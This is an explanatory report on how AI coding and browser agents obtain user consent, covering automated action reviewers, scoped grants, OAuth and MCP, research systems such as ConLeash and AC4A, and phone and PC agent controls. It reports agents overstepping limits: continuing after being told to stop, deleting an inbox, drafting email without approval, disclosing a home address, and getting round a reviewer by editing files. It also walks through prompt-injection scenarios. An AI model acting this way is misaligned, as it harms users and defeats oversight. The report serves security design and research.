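These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions out of equal totals, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode ones would contain serious harm, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Users also chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have favored one. The comparison and Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers both fit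 its claim that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, but the comparison alone can't establish that claim.

Two academic tests produced worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted extent of the work was not. The reviewer missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Over a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the reviewer, because the agent made them by editing project files. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues chose these tasks for their ambiguity, so the rates don't describe ordinary work. But they do show a gap in the reviewer's coverage, since an agent that can't use a command may get the same result by editing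 a file.

The other test concerns commands that hide their effects, which are hard for both automated reviewers and programmers to judge. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which normally removes old build files and rebuilds the program. Depending on a file in the project, the command may delete only temporary files, or the source code and its whole history.

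The researchers built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way and paired each with a version in which the same command was harmless. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage, compared with 71.6% when nothing reviewed the commands. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. Neither the agent nor the reviewing model was Anthropic's, so these rates don't measure the product that customers use. A better model would still lack the necessary information unless it inspected the project first.

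Their remedy, Caper, runs the command in a sandbox without network access and reports the effects to the reviewer, which decides whether to keep or undo the changes. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code, damage fell to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks and 10.0% on the others, and it blocked only 2% of the harmless twins. Like YoloFS, Caper can undo changes to files but can't unsend an email.

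### Errors that repeat

When millions of people rely on the same automated reviewer, its mistakes affect all of them. Human reviewers differ, so a command that one person approves may alarm another. An attacker who finds a harmful command that the automated reviewer accepts can reasonably expect it to work on many users, at least until the company notices.

The usual reply is that a company can fix such a fault for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with some of the faults Apollo found, whereas nobody can stop a million users from approving requests out of habit. This is persuasive for faults that somebody reports, but less so for those that go unnoticed, and automatic approval gives users fewer chances to notice them.

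A lower miss rate may not mean less harm if agents also do more work. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. If an agent works longer and attempts twice as many dangerous actions, the reviewer has to halve its miss rate just to keep the amount of damage the same.

### Rules that change without a prompt

A consent prompt alerts the user before an action happens, but in auto mode an approved action runs without one. Claude Code notifies the user about blocked actions, but in most sessions the agent gets only the name of the rule that the action broke, without a written explanation.

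The reviewer's rules can also change. In March, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions the reviewer blocked. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reviewer allows this by default in the project the user is working on. Someone who turned on auto mode in March and never changed the settings now has an agent with wider permissions.

Both companies let users inspect much of this. Claude Code can print its full lists of rules, and a user who wants to approve every push can add a rule that requires a prompt. OpenAI publishes the policy its reviewer follows and lets users replace it with their own. This helps administrators and researchers, but ordinary users are about as unlikely to study a reviewer's policy as they were to read the permission lists Android showed at installation.

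### In what sense the user has consented

The most serious objection is that a reviewer infers consent from things the user said for other reasons. Anthropic examined the overreach its reviewer had missed and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but mistaken something in the conversation for permission. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

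An automated reviewer's inference about what a user would allow is not the user's agreement. Defenders can answer that a click on a prompt is often no better as evidence of consent. The testers' approval of 86% of clearly dangerous commands supports that answer, but it shows only that prompts are weak.

Auto mode does rest on consent in a more modest sense. A manager who lets an assistant sign routine orders has agreed to the arrangement, though not to each order. We can call that consent if the manager knows roughly what the assistant may sign, can look at the orders afterwards and can end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* gives a good example in Kai, an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. He knows what he has given up, and he still makes the decisions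 that affect other people himself.

Someone who opens a Claude app and finds auto mode already on has agreed to much less. They are closer to a Chrome user whose browser records motion access as "granted" without having prompted them. A notice and an easy way to switch back both help, but neither shows that the user understood the arrangement.

Prediction is an even weaker justification for deciding in the user's place, because correctly guessing that someone would agree is not the same as getting their agreement. In the study of 205 people, participants could have given the assistant a lasting answer every time, but in more than half of their decisions about necessary data, they asked it to check with them again. To follow their wishes, a predictor would have had to do the same.

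Users can narrow what they have delegated by stating a limit in the conversation. If someone writes "don't push", Claude Code's reviewer will block a push it would normally allow, and the agent can't lift the limit by deciding that the reason for it has passed. However, the reviewer looks for the limit in the conversation each time, so the limit may be lost when Claude Code condenses the earlier messages of a long session. Anthropic therefore advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

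## Rules and scoped grants set before the agent acts

Ordinary code enforces a deny rule, and nothing the model writes can change the result, so the rule gives a firmer guarantee than a limit stated in conversation. The same kind of code can enforce much narrower rules, such as a grant to send one message to one person.

### One email under two grants

Suppose a user has a quarterly report open and types "email this report to Ana". The agent will call a mail tool and fill in arguments including the recipient, text and attachment. The user may already have given the agent general permission to use mail, or the host could create a grant for this request alone.

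| | Broad mail grant | Scoped grant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Everything the mail service offers, including search and deletion | Sending only |
| Recipient | Anyone | Ana's address |
| Resource | Any file the agent can read | This report |
| Other arguments | Anything | One attachment and no copies to others |
| Time | Until the user revokes it | The next hour |
| Task | Anything | One message, after which the grant ends |

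If the report quotes a web page with a planted instruction to send the payroll file to a stranger, the agent may follow it. Under the broad grant, the host sends the file because the permission is valid. The scoped grant covers neither the address nor the file, so the host blocks the call without having to detect the attack.

The rule should cover hidden copies as well as the main recipient, or the agent could bcc a stranger. The host should also take Ana's address from the user's contacts, because an agent that searches old emails for it may find one that an attacker supplied. If the agent can write to the report's folder, it could overwrite the report with the payroll file and send that to Ana under the report's name. The host can prevent this by locking the report's contents when the user makes the request.

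### OAuth scopes and what MCP requires

Many online services already let users give other software limited access through a standard called OAuth. The user signs in on the service's own page and agrees to specific scopes, such as reading files. The service then issues a token, a string that the software sends with each request in place of a password. The server refuses any request that the token doesn't cover, regardless of the AI agent's goal.

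Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) explains how agents use OAuth to reach protected servers over the web:

1. The host sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and names the scope it needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The host opens a browser page where the user signs in and agrees to that scope.
3. The host receives a token and repeats the request.
4. Later, the agent tries to change a file. The server refuses again and names `files:write`, and the host can go back to the user for it.

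The fourth step works much like a first-use prompt on a phone. MCP added it in late 2025, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025). Each token works with only one server. A server must reject tokens issued for another server and must not pass them on, so a malicious calendar server can't use its token to read the user's mail.

Scopes tend to accumulate. When the host requests a new one, MCP advises it to request the earlier ones again so that the agent keeps them. After a month, the token may cover everything the agent has ever needed. Some services also issue refresh tokens, which let the host renew its access without asking the user again. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, expects refresh tokens to become more important because agents can keep working long after the user's first request.

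Some users never see a consent page. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's own computer should instead use credentials they find there. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* explains that an administrator can authorize a connection to Claude once and employees inherit the access. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reported that the July 2026 revision moves critical security duties from the protocol to developers and operators.

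An OAuth scope for sending mail would usually let the agent write to anyone, so it can't express the grant for Ana. MCP lets a server choose the required scope based on a request's arguments. A mail server could therefore require an extra scope for recipients outside the company, but its developer would have to design that.

Yan measured how coarse such scopes are by sorting 120 MCP tools into "read", "write" and "admin", then translating those labels into consequences such as deleting or spending. The translated labels exactly matched human labels for 16.7% of the tools, compared with 72.5% for labels that a language model assigned after reading each tool's description.

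The host therefore has to set most of the limits on what an agent can access. The Model Context Protocol advises hosts to show users a tool's inputs before the call, to prevent leaks. It also requires hosts to distrust a server's labels for its own tools unless they trust the server. For example, a developer may label a tool read-only when it can also change data.

### Reusing consent inside a boundary

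*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between the host and its tools and tries to build scoped grants from users' answers. In the paper's main example, which is similar to the email to Ana, an agent tries to send a financial report, and an ordinary prompt offers "Allow" or "Always Allow". "Always Allow" permits every later email, with any attachment, to anyone. ConLeash instead offers choices that combine a set of files with a set of recipients, and it asks again only when a call goes beyond the user's choice.

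ConLeash describes each call by the source of the data, its destination, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. It uses the symbol ⊑ for "is no broader than". A new call *c* falls within an earlier consent *c*′ only if it is no broader in any of the four respects:

*c* ⊑ *c*′ if and only if source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′.

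A file is narrower than its folder, and a folder is narrower than the whole computer. Permission to read the sales folder therefore covers reading a price list inside it, but not reading the user's home folder or deleting the price list. If no rule covers a call, or the most specific rules disagree, ConLeash asks the user.

ConLeash keeps data labeled as sensitive when its form changes, so if the agent compresses a sensitive file and attaches the archive, the archive is treated as sensitive too. Users can also write bans in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. Later approvals do not override these bans.

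Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. They judged that 291 calls crossed a boundary the user had set. ConLeash caught 278 of these (95.5%), and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. In one session, the user had authorized work in one project, but the agent deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed the deletion as a local file operation.

This comparison used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide what counted as a crossing, which favours ConLeash. Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode looks for dangerous actions rather than boundary crossings. Many of the crossings may have been things the developers wanted. Crossings made up a fifth of all calls, so a ConLeash user would still face a prompt or a block about that often.

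ConLeash uses fixed rules to decide on each call, but a language model first assigns the call the four labels. Applying the rules takes 8.2 milliseconds and labeling takes 4.69 seconds, although storing labels in advance could remove most of the delay. If the model gets a label wrong, the rules enforce the wrong boundary. On invented sequences of calls in which the agent broke a user's ban, ConLeash stopped 86% of those that involved one server and 74% of those that involved several. It missed some because its rule language couldn't express the ban, such as a ban on ever inviting outsiders to calendar events. The rule language also can't express "allow for today".

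### Sixteen people try it

Li and colleagues then had 16 people with experience using AI agents each do three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. Beforehand, thirteen of them said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

Participants chose a lasting grant in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash's lasting grants were limited in scope, and they let 41.9% of tool calls proceed without another prompt. People seem more willing to grant lasting permission when it covers less.

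In three further tasks, participants wrote their own bans, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. The other three were too vague for it to enforce correctly. One was "don't touch my photos", which a user might naturally write and an assistant would probably understand.

Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and all 16 said they would trust it over auto mode if the two disagreed. But in the example they saw, auto mode judged an action safe and ConLeash wanted to ask, and most people would choose to be asked in a single hypothetical case. Li and colleagues also used a small sample, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. The bigger uncertainty is whether users will refuse the calls they should at the boundary, because ConLeash protects them there only if they do.

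### Permissions attached to the data

A rule about a mail tool doesn't apply if the agent opens the user's mail in a browser. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) addresses this by attaching permissions to the data instead of the tool.

In AC4A, each application arranges its data in a tree. A calendar's tree divides into years, months and days. A permission combines a branch of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. The application's developer also supplies a function that lists the permissions each call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if none remain. If the agent requests events from 1 January to 15 February but the user has granted only January, AC4A blocks the call and shows the user that permission for 1 to 15 February is missing.

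In a demonstration, a user let an agent read the calendar for June. The agent could find free days that month, but AC4A stopped it from reading July. AC4A also stopped it from adding an event on 29 June, because the grant covered only reading. The agent needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the user's credit card.

The same permissions applied when the agent used a browser. Before the agent saw a page, AC4A put dark boxes over the parts the agent wasn't allowed to see. This is a good way to prevent workarounds like the coding agents' use of a shell command to print a forbidden file, at least for routes that somebody has mapped.

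That mapping is the weak point. If a calendar's function reports that a call needs only January, but the call also reads part of February, AC4A still allows the call. On web pages, anything unmapped stays visible. Sharma and Grossman mapped Microsoft's Outlook calendar without the company's help, but a redesign could break their map. Their two case studies, a noughts-and-crosses game and the flight booking, show that the checks work as designed, but not how often such maps would be wrong in daily use or whether ordinary users would bother to set such detailed permissions.

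AC4A also lacks some of the limits in the grant for Ana. Permissions last until the user removes them. If a user lets an agent change one event on a given day, the agent can also delete another event on that day, and it can still do so a week later. A user also cannot cap an amount, for example by allowing only purchases under $200.

### Sandboxes as a form of scope

A sandbox grants access by location, for example to one project folder and not to the network. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to code that a rule about command arguments can't cover, such as whatever "python3 setup.py" runs.

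Sandboxes are poor at finer distinctions. Once the agent can send mail, a sandbox can't allow messages to Ana but block those to a stranger. A sandbox also restricts only what happens on its own machine. A mail tool on a remote MCP server runs on someone else's computer, where only the token's scope and the server's own checks restrict it. Sharma and Grossman make a similar point about IsolateGPT, which keeps tools apart by running each in a separate sandbox but doesn't determine which of the user's data each one may reach.

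MCP servers can now supply interactive pages, which the host displays in a sandboxed frame, much as browsers do with advertisements. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), an action that starts inside the frame goes through the same consent process as any other tool call.

### What 21 proposals leave out

There are many systems like ConLeash and AC4A. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let permissions differ between users, and sorted them by how each handles three stages.

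| Stage | Approaches, from least user control to most |
|---|---|
| The user states a policy | No way to state one; ordinary language; security labels; a choice of fixed options; structured rules; any code the user writes |
| The system turns it into an internal policy | A model predicts it; a model translates the user's words; a fixed procedure translates them; the system uses them exactly as written |
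| The system enforces it | Trust in the agent; checks by outside tools; a reviewing model; code that a model writes for each task; code that a model writes once from the policy; checks without AI; the user's decision on each action |

Of these proposals, 12 try to keep the user's effort low, 11 express policies in a formal language, and 12 enforce policies deterministically, meaning that the same call always gets the same answer. Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully achieves all three aims. But they list FORGE under all three, so their conclusion depends on how strictly they read "fully". They don't count AC4A as deterministic, because the applications' functions could use AI.

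The aims are hard to combine because policies are easiest to state in ordinary language, which then has to be translated. A model can do that, but errors in its translation weaken the guarantee. Yan built a program that used a model to sort MCP tools by consequence, then simulated a user who had banned each type of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a ban should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut this to 11%. The model also labeled some difficult tools differently when given the same description again.

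Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better on this in Michael and Roesner's tests.

### An experiment with 113 people

Even a perfect enforcement system needs someone to choose the rules. In August 2026, Yan recruited 113 adults in the United States who didn't work in software and had them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and tidying up. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

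One group of 34 people allowed or refused each action. A second group of 44 had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions through and passed ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group of 35 first set rules for whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act when it came to spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

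The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach: 39.6%, compared with 59.6% for those who decided on every action and 53.9% for those with the automated reviewer. After adjustment, rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which means they let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person.

Rule writers gained little in return. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but when Yan included the time spent setting rules, their total was 129 seconds compared with 142. That difference could be due to chance. All three groups reported feeling in control.

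### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants had 140 rules to set, and they chose "ask" for 114 of them. Only 16 rules said "never" and ten said "allow". The seven overreach actions came up 245 times among the 35 rule writers, with these results:

| Rule | Overreach actions covered | Carried out | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
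| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

When the assistant asked, rule writers approved 66.8% of the overreach. People in the first group approved 40.3% of the same kinds of action, and those with the automated reviewer approved 46.1%. If rule writers had approved at the first group's rate, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, roughly as much as the first group blocked. The rules themselves therefore did little harm, and almost all of the difference came from how people answered the prompts.

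Differences in who saw the prompts may explain part of the gap. People who chose "never" for private information received no prompts about it, which left the less cautious people to answer. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if rule writers had refused every action that their rules settled without a prompt, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, still well above 40%. Perhaps writing rules also made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though that can't be tested with Yan's data.

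Some participants also went against their own earlier views. Before the simulation, Yan had asked everyone how the assistant should handle eight similar situations. In 56 cases, a rule writer had answered "never", then set a rule to "ask", and later faced the matching action. The rule writer approved the action in 24 of those cases.

"Ask" only postpones the decision, although it looks like a cautious compromise between the other two options. It was a reasonable choice for spending, since "never" would have prevented the airport ride and "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass. But for private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action with no downside, and only ten of the 35 chose "never". Yan didn't ask for their reasons, but suggests that deciding case by case may have seemed reasonable to people who didn't know which cases would come up.

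### How far the experiment reaches

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules. This could have biased the comparison if the late recruits differed from the original participants, so Yan repeated the analysis without them. Only 16 rule writers remained, but they still blocked 25 points less overreach than people who decided on every action. The late recruits therefore don't seem to have caused the result.

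The comparison with automated review is weaker. Rule writers blocked 14.5 points less overreach than that group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The automated reviewer also happened to refer every case of overreach to the user, and one that missed some would have done worse.

The three designs differed in several ways, including when people made decisions and how many prompts they saw, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, and the session lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show whether people improve their rules after a bad surprise. Yan also counted anything outside the assigned tasks as overreach, even a call to the airport to confirm the flight. In the first group, 88% approved that call, and many real travellers might welcome it.

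The categories were also very broad. "Send or publish information" covered both a reply to a dinner host and a public post about the user's travels. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient after the user has approved several, which is similar to what ConLeash does. The two studies are fairly consistent, since people avoided permanent answers to broad questions and gave them more readily to narrow ones. But no one has tested whether narrower rules would reduce the overreach in Yan's simulation.

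### Where a scope helps and where it can't

Scoped grants work best when the user can specify the limits before the agent starts and legitimate work rarely crosses them. The email to Ana meets both conditions. The request includes the recipient and the file, so the host could draft the grant and the user would only have to confirm it. That would avoid the problem in Yan's experiment, where people had to write general rules for a day they hadn't seen yet. A scoped grant also works while the user is asleep.

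A scope can't prevent harm done within it. In the email to Ana, a planted instruction might keep the same recipient and attachment but change the text to ask her to pay an invoice into a new bank account. The message comes from the user's real address, and every check passes. The attached report may also contain a colleague's salary that Ana shouldn't see. In a subtler case from Sharma and Grossman, an agent with access to only this week's calendar sees that a meeting repeats weekly and so learns about next week too.

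Narrowing the grant further doesn't solve this, because the user wants the agent to write to Ana, and a list of permitted addresses can't show whether the message is right. A review screen, like the one for bill payments, would let the user check the finished email before the agent sends it.

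## Assistants that act through apps, browsers and operating systems

A host can hold an email for review if the agent sends it through the host's mail tool. An assistant that operates a browser may instead open the user's webmail and press "Send". The mail service then receives an ordinary request from the user's account.

An agent has inherited access when it acts with permissions the user gave earlier, often for another purpose, to the app, website or browser it works through. This happens on phones because Android and iOS give permissions to apps. Suppose a user gives a note-taking app microphone access to record lectures, and an update adds an agent that listens to meetings to identify tasks. The operating system doesn't ask the user again because the app already has microphone permission.

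*The Agent Clicks Approve* explains that a browser agent also inherits the user's logins, because the browser's cookies authenticate its requests. Huang (2025) adds in a set of Microsoft slides, *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, that agents may have the user's browsing history and payment information.

How much of the user's access an agent inherits depends on where it runs. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes agents that run as browser extensions and have full access to whatever the user's open browser can reach, including signed-in sessions. Other agents open a new browser on the same computer or use an isolated one on a remote machine. Isolation removes much of the inherited access, but some remote agents let the user sign in during a task and keep the login for later.

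### A site that already has the user's location

Suppose someone let a pizza chain's website use their location last year to find the nearest branch, and the browser saved that permission. Today they ask a browser agent to compare delivery times at that chain and two other restaurants.

The agent opens the chain's site, and the site's script requests the user's location. The browser supplies the coordinates without a prompt because the permission for that origin is already recorded as "granted". The site fills in a delivery address, 14 Elm Road, which the agent reads from the page. The agent then opens the second restaurant's site and types the same address into a form. The second restaurant then has the user's location, even if the user once refused it location permission.

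Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but a browser agent reads pages from both sites. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) points out that agentic browsers keep a history of what the agent has observed, so data from one page may remain available to the agent on the next.

The user probably doesn't mind in this case, since a restaurant needs an address to estimate a delivery time. But if the user had only asked whether the chain sells gluten-free pizza, its site could have obtained the coordinates the same way. The stored grant records which site has permission, but not whether a person or an agent opened the page, or why.

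Google gives its own assistant a separate location setting. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* lists switches for precise location, the microphone, sharing the current tab and browsing on the user's behalf. With precise location off, Gemini can only estimate the user's location from the computer's IP address. The switch controls only the location data Gemini gets directly, so it wouldn't hide an address that the pizza site had printed on the page.

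A browser could instead suspend a site's stored sensor grants while an agent is using the site, and restore one only if the task needs it. Restoring a grant would require another prompt, which the user may not be there to answer. The location standard's rule against sending positions to hidden pages might also help, since an agent often works in a tab the user isn't viewing. But if the browser counts the agent's tab as visible, the site could still get the user's location when nobody is looking at the page.

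### Five commercial agents in mid-2026

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested how five commercial agents handled users' permissions. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account. If an agent let users grant permissions, they gave it access to a Gmail account or a folder and asked it to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each available setting, then revoked the access and tried again to check whether the agent kept access that its menus showed as removed.

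| Agent | What the user could control | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | It asked about every action covered by a permission, and users couldn't approve any in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions for its remote browser | It used Gmail freely |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
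| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Approval of access to folders | Users couldn't revoke a session's access within the app |
| Codex | Approval of actions, or an automated reviewer that was off by default | The reviewer, once on, covered every tool in the session |

The Claude chatbot's unapproved action was the email draft described earlier. According to the browser's log, Claude had marked the request as needing no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

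They concluded that a model had silently reviewed the action in the user's place. The log is good evidence that the software didn't require approval, but it doesn't show why. Claude's explanation is weaker evidence, because a chatbot can guess wrongly about the software around it. A fixed exemption for drafts could have produced the same log entry. Either way, users couldn't make Claude ask before every draft and could only block the tool.

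Cowork's permissions lasted too long. A new session started without the permissions of earlier ones, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and regained their folder access when the user reopened them. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could end that access only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling Cowork. An expiry rule like Android's for unused apps would at least have limited how long a forgotten session remained a risk.

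In one test, ChatGPT cited OpenAI's safety checks when it refused to send an email that the researchers had worded like a prompt injection. Hidden review can therefore remove access as well as grant it.

The tests covered only two companies and a handful of tasks. Agents may also behave differently from one run to the next, so Michael and Roesner repeated the tests that gave surprising results. They also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found similar faults, including coarse permissions and missing or deceptive ways to revoke them.

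Anthropic's browser extension now shows automated review as a mode that users can switch off. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users can also see which sites they have given standing permission and revoke it for any of them. Even on those sites, Claude must ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. The rule on authorizations addresses the attacks in which browser agents approved access for themselves, but only if something other than the model enforces it.

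These changes don't show that Anthropic has fixed the two faults, because the guide covers websites and the faults involved a Gmail connection and folders on the user's computer.

### How Chrome limits its own agent

In January 2026, Google launched auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome. Gemini works in a tab with a glowing border and lists its steps in a side panel, 9to5Google (2026) reported. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan before the task starts. Gemini can then use the sites the user is signed in to.

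Chrome's designers recognized that such an agent could undo the browser's separation of websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes their response, which limits each task to a set of relevant origins. The full design has one list of origins the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. If an advertisement's frame comes from an origin on neither list, Chrome doesn't pass its contents to the model. The component that decides which origins are relevant receives no untrusted web content, so instructions planted in a web page can't influence it directly.

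In the pizza example, these limits should stop the agent from taking the address to an unrelated site, but not from passing it between the three restaurants, because the task involves all of them. Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act.

Chrome adds a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. Google Cloud describes it as a gatekeeper that receives only metadata about the action, not the web page.

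Some decisions still go to the user. Chrome asks before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites, and ordinary code checks the address against a list, so the check doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Chrome also asks before it signs the agent in with a saved password, and it never gives the password to the model. The protection for purchases and messages is less certain. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" so that users can approve the step or complete it themselves.

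Files need separate treatment because selecting a file in a browser's file picker counts as permission, and an agent might make the selection. Setting names in source code from Chromium (2025) suggest that Chrome blocks one kind of file picker by default while the agent is acting. The same code turns on prompts for sensitive sites but leaves off prompts for every new site.

Pressing "Stop" in the browser may not end an assistant's task. Gemini Spark, a Google assistant for longer delegated tasks, can use auto browse in the user's own Chrome. If the user presses "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, Spark may try to continue another way, such as in a remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a separate "Stop" in Spark. Spark may also move to the remote browser if the user closes the laptop. It then loses some of the access it inherited, because when a site asks for a login,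 the task stops until the user takes over.

Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and holds users responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. Its most expensive plan allows up to 200 tasks a day. If each took three minutes, a user who monitored them all would spend ten hours a day doing so.

Websites may eventually offer tools directly to browser agents through WebMCP, a proposed web standard. A permissions policy controls which documents can use it, as with motion sensors in embedded frames (Google, 2026). A draft function lets a tool request the user's input while it runs, but how to manage consent when several parties are involved is still under discussion (Google, 2026).

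### Android's controls on apps and agents

On Android, Gemini can work only in the apps the user allows and starts automating a task only when the user tells it to, according to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*. Google designed it to ask before making a purchase. While Gemini operates an app, Android shows a notification that the user can't dismiss, with an option to watch the agent's progress. This is easier to notice than a dot that disappears after a few seconds, but only if the user looks at the phone while the agent is working.

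Agents can use apps in two ways. An app's developer can offer AppFunctions, named functions that work much like MCP tools on the phone. For apps without suitable functions, Google (2026) announced a framework that lets an assistant operate the app's ordinary screens.

In an example from Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, a user asks an agent to find a noodle recipe in an email from Lisa and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent searches the email app, then calls a function in the shopping app. Neither app needs access to the other because the agent carries the data between them. The agent can combine information that Android's ordinary app permissions would keep separate.

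A program needs the Android permission EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS to call AppFunctions. Unlike a browser's cookies, this permission identifies the agent as the caller. But it is broad, because the same function could search for Lisa's recipe or for medical results, depending on the search words. In May 2026, Google was still testing Gemini's use of AppFunctions with a limited group.

Screen automation raises a different problem, because many permissions depend on a tap reflecting what the user expects. Micinski and colleagues found that people expect an app to use a sensor after they tap a clearly related button. If an agent taps the button, the app may get the same access even though the user didn't expect it. Similarly, an app allowed to access location only while in use could receive the location because the agent opened it.

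The default is stricter for companies. Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* notes that Android 17, released in June 2026, blocks agent automation inside work profiles, the separate area of a phone that an employer manages.

Google is also making agents easier to find. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) describes a new "Agents" page in an August test version, for agents that can read information or act within apps. The page appears to cover other companies' agents as well as Google's. *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the stable version came out on 10 November, though features in a test version don't always reach the stable one.

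Google's plans also include a 24-hour history of which assistants were active and which apps they used. That would suit someone who checks each morning, but someone who returned to their phone on Monday would find no record of Friday night. A list of apps also wouldn't show which messages an assistant had sent or to whom.

### A separate account on Windows

Microsoft has addressed inherited access more directly. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Copilot Actions, an agent that uses a PC's apps and files, runs under a separate account from the user's. Windows can then distinguish the agent's actions from the user's and deny the agent a file that the user can open.

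Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which agents work in a separate Windows session with its own desktop, which limits what they can see of the user's screen. The feature is off by default. An administrator has to turn it on, and the setting then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Agents can use any app installed for all users, so keeping an app from them means installing it only for particular users.

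File access is much coarser. Windows asks before an agent can access the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The user can always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it, but the choice covers all six folders together. An agent given access to fetch one invoice from Downloads can therefore also read and change the family photos. This falls well short of Microsoft's own principles, which call for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound".

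It is still better than the first version, which gave agents access to all six folders as soon as someone turned the feature on. A later preview added the consent dialog and a settings page for each agent.

A separate Windows account also protects only what Windows controls. If the user signs the agent in to webmail, the mail service treats the agent's requests as the user's. The agent may then find a bank statement in the mailbox, even though Windows blocks it from opening the copy in the user's Documents folder.

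Microsoft has since added *Microsoft Execution Containers*, which restrict agents on Windows 11 according to a policy. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview that lets employers approve particular agents and confine them to these containers. A computer with an unapproved agent loses access to company data. Employees therefore don't have to decide which agents to allow, but people using their own computers have no administrator to decide for them.

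### Missing controls in two incidents

In the inbox deletions that Yan describes, the host lacked a rule to hold every deletion until the safety researcher approved it. Such a rule would have worked even if the model had not followed her instruction to confirm first.

The agent also continued after the user told it to stop, so a stop button should cut off the agent's tool calls instead of sending the model another message. Some emails would still have been deleted before she could react, so the host should also have moved deleted emails to a folder where she could restore them. A list of permitted apps wouldn't have helped, because she wanted the agent to work on her mail.

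The second incident was an irreversible disclosure. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 *Guardian* report by Johana Bhuiyan that Meta's AI agent, Muse, gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house.

A complete ban on sharing the address might have been impractical, since sellers often give it to a buyer once they have agreed on a sale. The user needed to decide which buyer received it and when. A host could have enforced this by holding any message that contained the address until the user approved the recipient.
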